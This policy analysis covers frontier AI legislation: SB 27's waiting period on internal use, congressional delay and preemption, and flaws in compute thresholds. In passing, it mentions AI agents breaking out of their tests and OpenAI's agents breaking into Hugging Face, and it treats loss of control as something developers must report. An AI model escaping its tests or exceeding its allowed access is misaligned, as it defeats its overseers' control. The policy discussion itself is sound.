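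The bill would also impose a waiting period before a developer could use a new model to speed up its own AI research. If the period were three months and a developer finished a model on 1 June, it could sell the model immediately but couldn't use it to help design the next one until 1 September. Any change to the weights would restart the waiting period. SB 27 is stricter about internal use than public release, unlike most safety rules, because its supporters worry about AI systems that rapidly improve their successors.

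Unlike a stop order, this rule would apply to every company, and the models of racing companies support rules of that kind. It might also avoid the drawback that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found in limits on total computing power, because a developer would keep all its chips and could use more of them for safety, as long as safety work didn't count towards the cap.

But the bill would be easy to evade. It exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations, and Lifland and colleagues fear that companies would do their research with efficient smaller models instead. Companies could choose how to measure their computing power. A start-up outside the cap could use a large developer's newest model for research and pass on the results. Independent verification of the companies' figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit them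 before then.

From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also set other limits on the pace of AI progress, or require a minimum amount of computing power for safety. This would greatly expand the disaster-response agency's work on frontier AI, which so far consists mainly of receiving reports. Fines could reach $1 million a day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever was higher, but that percentage is also blank.

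### Can governments use these powers well?

Critics doubt that officials understand the technology well enough. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had not hired the experts it needed and had created an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, according to PYMNTS. Kessler did little to refute this when a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable 5. He replied that assessment was CAISI's job, but that didn't establish that CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out.

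Bullock argues that this objection is a reason to legislate now, because a government can't build expertise in the middle of an emergency. The draft federal bill he analyses would have given CAISI $100 million a year. This is about 3% of what the smallest developer classed as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act spends on AI, but it could fund several hundred well-paid specialists. Licensed private verifiers could do some of the testing, but the government would still need its own expertise.

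The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for judging the danger. If he has published any, he must apply them and produce a technical assessment before he makes the finding for a final order, but otherwise he doesn't have to produce an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring him to publish methods.

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee. They need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked for developers or might want to. The June executive order could also allow favouritism, because developers help choose which "trusted partners" get a powerful model first, and those partners could gain an advantage over their competitors. The Fable 5 order began with a complaint from another technology company, although Kessler denied that it was "based on a phone call". Publishing the criteria for early access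 and the reasons for each decision would make favours easier to spot. Giving the work to an agency with its own testers would also help, because they wouldn't have to rely on a company's claims about itself or a competitor.

The James Madison Institute worries more about politicians, arguing that any power to block models "will inevitably become a tool of political power". The Fable 5 episode gives this argument some support. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but a company in Anthropic's position would have had trouble finding out whether they did.

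The institute prefers voluntary testing, which requires no new powers. But in June, when Congress had created no such power for AI models, the administration relied on an old export rule instead. A statute with written grounds, time limits and judicial review would leave less room for favouritism than a rule that officials can interpret broadly, though it would still leave some, especially if that review came late.

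The hardest objection to answer is that governments depend on what companies tell them. CAISI tests the models it receives, and a voluntary programme reveals little about a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders contains no separate power to inspect a company. The bill's reporting rules would help, because developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under these rules. Amodei and one of the federal proposals suggest placing evaluators inside the companies, where they could see problems that are never reported.

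The government needs information about a model before its developer publishes the weights. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off because the model ran on servers the company controlled. If thousands of people had already downloaded it, an order to Anthropic would not have disabled their copies.

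## Why legislatures are slow to act on AI

Congress had plenty of time to pass a law on dangerous models before the Fable 5 episode. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley that the United States should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. In September 2026, 40 months later, the two senators were still pressing for a vote on a bill to set up federal testing (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

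Legal scholars call the lag between technology and law the pacing problem. Law professor Gary Marchant described two causes of it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Legislators tend to write laws as if technology will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to respond. With frontier AI, the second cause mattered first, because for several years there was hardly any law to become outdated.

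Even a quick legislature would face a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, legislators could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and it is hard to change. City planners in 1900 could easily have made room for alternatives to the car, but few foresaw the traffic deaths. By 1960 the deaths were plain to see, but suburbs had already been built around the car.

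AI fits this pattern fairly well. In 2021 hardly any legislator would have thought of regulating AI agents that break out of their tests. By 2026 the danger was easy to describe, but hundreds of millions of people used the models and businesses had built products on them. But a motorway lasts for decades, while developers replace their models every few months, so a legislature that misses one model can still regulate the next. The main exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies.

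### Preemption as the price of a federal law

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Displacing state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the majority included Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. He had championed the ban but voted to remove it after a five-year compromise he had negotiated collapsed at the last moment.

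*AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that supporters of preempting state AI laws tried again with the yearly defence bill, but preemption divided Republicans and President Trump didn't get it. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. A president can't repeal a state's law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some of the states' federal broadband money. Two days earlier Everett had quoted the Republican senator Mike Rounds, who thought states were acting "because Congress is slow in getting something done for the country".

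In March 2026 the White House published a blueprint for a federal law. It would override state laws that put "undue burdens" on AI, but states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, according to Biometric Update. States could not regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". That would rule out much of what California's SB 53 does. A group of House Democrats responded with a bill to counteract the moratorium on state AI laws (Nextgov, *Tech bills of the week*, 2026).

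In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan offered a compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, replacing the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules that state attorneys general could enforce. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported immediate objections. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the floor that states had set into "a federal ceiling".

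House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft the day it appeared, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte. He supported preempting state laws but didn't specify which ones or for how long. The Institute for Law and AI called the draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

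Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also has a three-year preemption. Its sponsors argue that national standards would spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Preemption can make a deal possible or prevent one, depending on how long it lasts. Suppose Democrats value a strong federal safety law at 10 and count each year that preemption blocks state laws as a loss of 2. They would accept up to five years of preemption. Republicans count the same safety law as a loss of 6 but value each year of preemption at 2, so they would reject the law without preemption and want at least three years of it. Any term between three and five years suits both parties.

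Now suppose Democrats expect to win the next election and think waiting would get them a law worth 5. They will accept at most two and a half years of preemption today, which is too little for the Republicans, so the deal fails even though nobody has changed their mind about AI.

Something like this may have happened in 2026. In March, *The bull and bear cases for AI framework* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news analysis on the congressman's website, reported that Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' commission, thought Democrats should wait until they had more leverage. It also said that Republicans had the opposite incentive and might offer concessions before the election that they would never make afterwards. But real parties are less united than those in the example. Trahan was willing to make a deal, and the 2025 moratorium failed partly because Republicans disagreed about it.

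### Six steps to a federal law

The FRONTIER Act has to get through the House committees, the full House, a Senate committee and the full Senate. The two chambers then have to agree on one text, and the president has to sign it. If a bill had a 70% chance at each of these six steps, and the chances were independent, it would have a 12% chance of becoming law. An opponent who halved the bill's chance at one step would cut its overall chance to 6%, while a supporter who made one step certain would raise the overall chance only to 17%.

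Congress also runs out of time. Each Congress lasts two years, and when it ends, all unfinished bills die and their sponsors have to start again. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved nine AI bills, according to Axios (2024). In June 2026 the same committee approved the ten AI bills listed in Govly's *Full Committee Markup of Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2026), and at least four of the titles were repeated from 2024. These were modest measures on subjects such as AI education and training for the federal workforce. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in a statement that she hoped the House would take up the new bills before this Congress ended (Office of Rep. Lofgren).

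*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the election. That week, it passed a bill on data centres and electricity costs. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) had noted that leaders expected no vote on AI regulation soon. Before an election, members would probably rather show voters a measure on electricity costs, because voters notice higher electricity bills but don't see a safer test environment at an AI company.

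It is also often unclear which committee should handle a safety bill. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction. Rival bills would give the work to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department for their testing programme. Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Each choice involves officials and committees with a reason to protect their own authority.

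In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes, but a bill can pass without a vote if no senator objects. The Democrat Mark Warner tried this on 29 September with a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the bill. He said that it gave the board too much power, that he wanted a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standard also had to address state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

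Cruz was working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the same day that their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated that his committee could not consider the bill before the election.

The president can also veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In September Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His blueprint shows that he would accept some legislation, mainly bills that limit the states. He would be least likely to sign a bill with weak preemption of state law and strong duties for developers.

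Democrats won both chambers in November, but some of these obstacles remain. Even if they hold 56 Senate seats, the most they could have, they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes and eleven to override a veto in the Senate. They will therefore probably still have to accept preemption to pass a bill, although they can now decide which bills get a vote and can ask for more in return.

Laws also take effect months after they are signed, because companies need time to comply and agencies need time to hire. California's law took effect three months after signing. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it in December, and it takes effect in January 2027, more than 18 months after it passed. Audits under the Illinois law start about 17 months after the governor signed it.

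### The argument over a new committee

Some senators want to solve the problem of jurisdiction with a committee devoted to AI. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported one such proposal in September. After the election, the idea became part of the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the Senate's new Democratic majority. In a letter of 19 November, John Hickenlooper told both men that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and suggested a select committee with the resources to keep up with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

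Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen replied with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee. Existing committees would oversee the industry while the Senate moved ahead with bills on safety, costs and national security. The bills would require independent evaluations and include liability for developers. The Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Democrats were still debating the best way to act quickly.

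How much a new committee would speed things up depends on whether it could send bills to the floor. The House set up select committees on climate change in 2007 and 2019 without that power. They held hearings and published reports, while the ordinary committees kept control of legislation. A Senate committee with power over AI bills would have to take it from Commerce and other committees, whose members may resist. If it shared the power with them, each bill could face an extra step. A joint committee might be more useful for settling differences between the chambers early, because its members would come from both.

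### What Congress knows, and who tells it

Members of Congress and their staff often don't know enough about AI to judge what companies tell them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says staff come to him with little more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how company briefings supply the missing information. Many of the people who could give better advice work for AI developers, which pay salaries Congress can't match.

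In 1972 Congress created its own advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees under a politically balanced board of legislators. Republicans closed it in 1995 as part of Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. In 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, took over some of the office's work, and it has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls that team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

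The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google together spent slightly more than that on lobbying in 2025, $48.5 million, though not all of it was about AI. Most of the money came from Meta and Google, which also lobby about privacy, competition and other issues. Zach Graves, one of Hammond's colleagues, thinks a modern OTA would need closer to $100 million a year. Kosar points out that this is tiny compared with the rest of the federal budget, but voters often think Congress already has too many staff.

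A new Office of Technology Assessment would probably improve the laws more than it would speed them up. An adviser who understood how developers test agents might have noticed that California's definition of a critical safety incident left out break-ins that hurt nobody. But advisers can't settle how long preemption should last, because that is a dispute over who should have power. Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. Later that year, the German government still joined France and Italy in opposing binding European rules for the models behind such systems.

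The AI industry also spends money on elections. In 2025, AI investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that favours safety rules. The effect of this spending is hard to measure, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked may quietly drop a bill and leave no record. The companies also want different laws, and several have asked for regulation. But opponents need to win at only one of the six steps, so the same amount of money is probably more effective at blocking a bill than at passing one.

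### California's second attempt

California's first AI safety law took two attempts, even though the state has a simpler path to passing laws. Democrats control both chambers and the governorship, most bills need only a simple majority, and fixed deadlines force votes by the end of each summer's session.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to more legal risk than the later law, and most of the large AI companies opposed it. Pho recalls that eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened against it, which was unusual. One of them, Lofgren, argued that the science of testing models was too immature to write into law.

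Newsom said the bill could give people a false sense of security. The expert report he then requested came out in June 2025. By then Wiener was already working on the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

California took 23 months to go from the introduction of SB 1047 to having SB 53 in effect. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after about eight months, signed SB 53 twelve months later, and the law took effect three months after that. The veto therefore accounts for over half of the delay. It also changed the kind of law California passed, since SB 53 mostly requires disclosure.

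### Europe's long negotiation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict rules for purposes such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. This approach made sense for a program that only sorts CVs but was a poor fit for a model that can also write software and explain chemistry. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the EU's national governments agreed on a position that postponed most of the details on general-purpose AI.

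In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for developers of general-purpose models to its version of the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European companies such as the French developer Mistral. Negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it. The duties for general-purpose models applied a year later, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, 63 months after the proposal.

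The original core of the Act, its strict rules for high-risk uses, is taking even longer. These rules should have applied from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to follow weren't ready. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and legislators agreed to it in well under a year, much less time than they had taken to write the rules. The new dates are December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. A job applicant will have waited 79 months for protections that the Commission proposed in 2021.

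Estimates from the evaluator METR allow a rough comparison between these delays and technical progress. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. The last column below shows this estimate for leading models at the start and end of each period.

| Route | Start | End | Months | Length of task |
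|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 in effect, January 2026 | 23 | Under 10 minutes; nearly 5 hours |
| EU, entry into force | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 | 9 seconds; about 20 minutes |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 9 seconds; nearly 2 hours |
| EU, enforcement of those duties | AI Act proposed, April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 9 seconds; more than 10 hours |
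| US Congress | Altman's testimony, May 2023 | No frontier safety law by December 2026 | 42 so far | About 5 minutes; more than 10 hours |

California was the fastest of the three, but the tasks that models could handle became about 30 times longer while it legislated. These figures cover only software tasks and don't measure how dangerous a model is, though software skills did allow OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

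### When legislatures move quickly

Legislatures can sometimes act quickly on AI. SB 53 took only about twelve months from introduction to taking effect. Transformer also counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 states in 2026, but that number is better evidence of interest than of speed, because most of the bills will fail and many have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Congress can act much faster after a disaster. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks and a bank rescue within 18 days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. Solender mentions the gun safety law of 2022, which became law 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. But Congress took 21 months after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash to change how the FAA certifies aircraft.

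The Hugging Face breach may have been too small to push Congress to pass a law. Members introduced several bills about frontier AI that month (Tech Policy Press, 2026), but nobody had died and none of the bills passed. In September Senator Brian Schatz said the Senate should return from its recess if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise deal with the subject afterwards. His approach is realistic about how Congress works, but it is a poor safety policy because the law would come after the harm it was meant to prevent.

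Laws written in a hurry can also be bad. The Patriot Act gave the government surveillance powers that it later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress spent years arguing over these powers and let some of them lapse in 2020.

Congress has also acted on AI without a national emergency. In May 2025, Trump signed a law against publishing sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, eleven months after senators introduced it. In January 2026, the Senate passed another bill to help victims of sexual deepfakes, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). The harm had identifiable victims, both parties wanted to stop it, and no developer's main business depended on it. Frontier safety bills have none of these advantages, which suggests that disagreement slows Congress at least as much as its procedures do.

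### Can delay produce better laws?

Cruz warned in September that Congress "must not legislate on the issue of artificial intelligence hastily". Europe's experience partly supports this view. If the EU had passed its original proposal within a year, the AI Act would have contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, and legislators would have had to amend it as soon as ChatGPT appeared. The long negotiation let them add the missing rules, but they were lucky that ChatGPT arrived before it ended.

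Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much legislators will learn and how easily they could correct a mistake. Suppose a well-designed law would save $2 billion a year and a badly designed one would cost $1 billion a year. Legislators who act now have a 50% chance of getting it right, but after a year of study they would have an 80% chance. If they can never amend the law, then over ten years acting now is worth

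10 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) = $5 billion

and waiting a year is worth

9 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1) = $12.6 billion.

So they should wait. But if they could act now and rewrite the law after a year with the same knowledge, acting now would be slightly better. They would gain an expected $0.5 billion in the first year and $12.6 billion after that, or $13.1 billion in all.

The example assumes that somebody uses the year to learn. California did, because Newsom consulted experts after his veto. Congress has spent much of the 17 months since the Senate's 99 to 1 vote arguing about preemption, and has learned little from that about how to test a model. The example also assumes that legislators can rewrite the law on time. In Congress, an amendment must go through the same committees, both chambers and the president's office, just as the original law did, so a senator who votes for an imperfect law has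 good reason to doubt that her colleagues will fix it a year later.

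## Why rules for AI go out of date

A legislature that rarely amends its laws needs wording that lasts. Laws on frontier AI treat a model as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds a set threshold, and many of their duties don't apply below it. Legislators had good reasons for choosing this test, but it has already begun to miss some models they would want to cover.

### Why lawmakers count operations

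A developer can't be sure what a model will be able to do until it has built and tested the model, but it knows roughly how much computing power training will use. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers allocate this computing power before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and officials can compare it across companies.

Compute also used to be a good guide to how capable a model was. When the EU drafted its AI Act, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and most small companies. SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. In a 2024 Associated Press story, Anthony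 Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, called the number of operations "sort of the best thing we have". The think tank Third Way finds that laws most often define a frontier model by its training compute.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10^26. The tenfold difference had a large effect at first. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that about 30 public models were above the European threshold in April 2025, and two were above the American one.

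### The same ability for less computing

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so they need fewer operations to produce a given ability. The table shows how the number of operations needed for an ability that takes 10^26 today would fall if efficiency improved sixfold a year, or only threefold.

| | Sixfold a year | Threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
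| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| After three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

At the faster rate, the training needed to reach the same ability also drops below the EU's line after about 15 months. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost less than $3 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper, so many more companies could afford it.

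California's legislators partly anticipated this. They wrote in the preamble to SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. They probably didn't expect the threshold to miss leading models in the law's first year.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that many had used far fewer and that people tend to overestimate how much computing power Anthropic's models need, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*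 (2026).

Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53, because the law covers any company that has trained at least one model above its compute threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks Fable and Mythos may well exceed it. But some of the law's duties apply to each model separately. Anthropic would have to publish a transparency report for a model above the threshold but not for one below it, even if the smaller model were better at hacking.

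The FRONTIER Act has the same gap in a more serious place, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk as a risk from "a frontier model", so the Secretary apparently couldn't use that power against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, whatever the model could do.

### What the count leaves out

Even an accurate count can mislead, because some kinds of training add much more ability per operation than others. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets a reward for doing them well. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training of this kind. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the gain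 came from letting the model think for longer. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do count reinforcement learning, but they give every operation the same weight.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to deal with. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it private, and spends another 5 × 10^25 on a student that is almost as good. Laws usually count only the student's training, so the model that customers use falls below the American threshold, although producing it took 3.5 × 10^26 operations in all. A rival that distilled the teacher without permission might never count as a frontier developer.

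Developers also use models to write training material for other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU includes such work in its count, but the FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't mention it or reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning and can take a lot of computing power to build.

A model can also become more capable after training ends. Its developer can give it more computing time for each question, or connect it to tools for writing and running code, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Neither change adds to training compute, so a model could gain a dangerous ability months after its developer had finished counting that compute.

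Epoch AI wrote its analysis with policy writers at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how laws count compute. Its most useful point for legislators is that lowering the compute thresholds would be enough if pre-training were the only part that had become more efficient. But developers have changed the whole process, and nobody yet knows how much each part contributes to ability, so a revised threshold might fail for the same reason as the old one.

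### More and more models above the line

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because companies keep buying more chips. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such a threshold would cover. They projected the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and divided it between large and small models in the same way as in the past. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

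| By the end of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the forecast range. But they had built the method using data from the same years, so the result supports it less than it seems to. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

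These forecasts are hard to check because many developers keep their training compute secret. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecast of 24 for the end of 2026 may be too high, since a leading developer trained most of its models that year below the threshold. Outside counts may also be too high. Epoch AI looked for large models from lesser-known laboratories by searching for benchmark scores as good as those of models known to have used more than 10^25 operations, but smaller models can reach the same scores as training becomes more efficient.

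Too many models above the compute threshold would strain regulators and burden companies that are years behind the leaders. But the extra models probably aren't harmless, because a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2028 should be much more capable than one trained with 10^26 in 2025. If the older model was dangerous enough to regulate, the newer one is too, unless hospitals, banks and governments have improved their defences in the meantime. The growing number of models therefore mainly creates a need for more staff and paperwork, but failing to cover an efficient model could make people less safe.

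One way to keep the number of models the law covers steady is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest. This would suit an agency with a fixed number of inspectors. But if one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, most of its rivals' new models could no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before.

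### The argument over 10^25

Another option, which Anthropic favours, is to lower the American compute threshold to the European one of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, criticised the idea on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute of leading models. Rules meant for the most advanced systems would then burden smaller firms and independent developers, which could absorb the cost less easily than richer companies.

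Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of this argument. If some of the models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 operations, they used less than ten times as many as the proposed line.

Sacks is right that more developers would come under the law. Kumar and Manning forecast that about three times as many models will exceed 10^25 as 10^26 at the end of 2026. The effect on small companies would depend on the other thresholds, though. The FRONTIER Act requires safety frameworks and compliance audits only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and no independent developer has spent that much. If California lowered its threshold, a small company above it would have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, which is a fairly light burden.

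Anthropic has an interest here as well, since it can afford lawyers that a start-up can't. But the change would also bring more of its own models under the law.

A lower threshold would go out of date too. Moving it from 10^26 to 10^25 makes up for about 15 months of progress if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 25 months if it improves threefold.

### A threshold that officials can only raise

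The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change its thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending by regulation, but only to "increase" them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least once every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and the reasons for it. A new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after the final regulation.

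This would let the Under Secretary exempt companies when the law covers too many. It works well for the money thresholds, because inflation pushes more companies over a fixed dollar amount, but it doesn't address efficient models that fall below the compute threshold.

The clause fits badly with its own criteria. The Under Secretary has to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If tests showed that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the Under Secretary would have to leave the threshold at 10^26 and ask Congress to lower it. It's also unclear whether the Under Secretary could reverse a mistaken increase.

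Under this schedule, if the Under Secretary took the full two years between reviews and then waited the minimum 180 days, a figure could be 30 months old before another replaced it. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 90 in that time.

A reasonable argument for a one-way clause is that lowering a threshold imposes duties and possible fines on companies that Congress chose to leave out, and legislators may want to vote on that themselves. But the revenue and spending thresholds already protect small companies from the heaviest duties, so Congress could let the Under Secretary lower only the compute threshold with little danger to start-ups. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can move its threshold in either direction.

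In California, only the legislature can change SB 53's definition of a developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, but legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The California Department of Technology collects public comments on the definitions but can't change them.

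### Revenue, spending, tests and lists

Legislators can choose other triggers for a developer's duties, alone or together with compute.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it fails over time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers know it before training | Efficient models fall below it |
| Revenue | Companies already record it | A rich laboratory may sell very little |
| Research spending | It includes experiments and unreleased models | Followers reach the same ability for less |
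| Measured capability | It is closest to the danger | Models outgrow the tests |
| An agency's list | Officials can add a model quickly | Officials may not know the model exists |

Revenue shows which developers can afford to comply. California's legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, and later raised it to $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would have only SB 53's lighter duties.

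Research spending is a better guide, because it includes failed training runs, teacher models and the experiments that make later models more efficient. The leading developers are also unlikely to fall below a spending threshold soon. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. The FRONTIER Act wouldn't count the part spent on serving customers, but the total is far above the Act's lower spending threshold.

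A company can copy an ability for much less than it cost to invent, and falling costs also weaken a cost limit for each model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* included dollar thresholds that would have risen with inflation. But computing usually gets cheaper, so a developer could have trained a larger model each year without reaching them.

A spending threshold works best if the duties it triggers cover all of a company's models, including the small ones. California's SB 27, by contrast, would exempt models below 10^25 and cover only developers that had trained at least one model above that level, as Lifland and colleagues explain.

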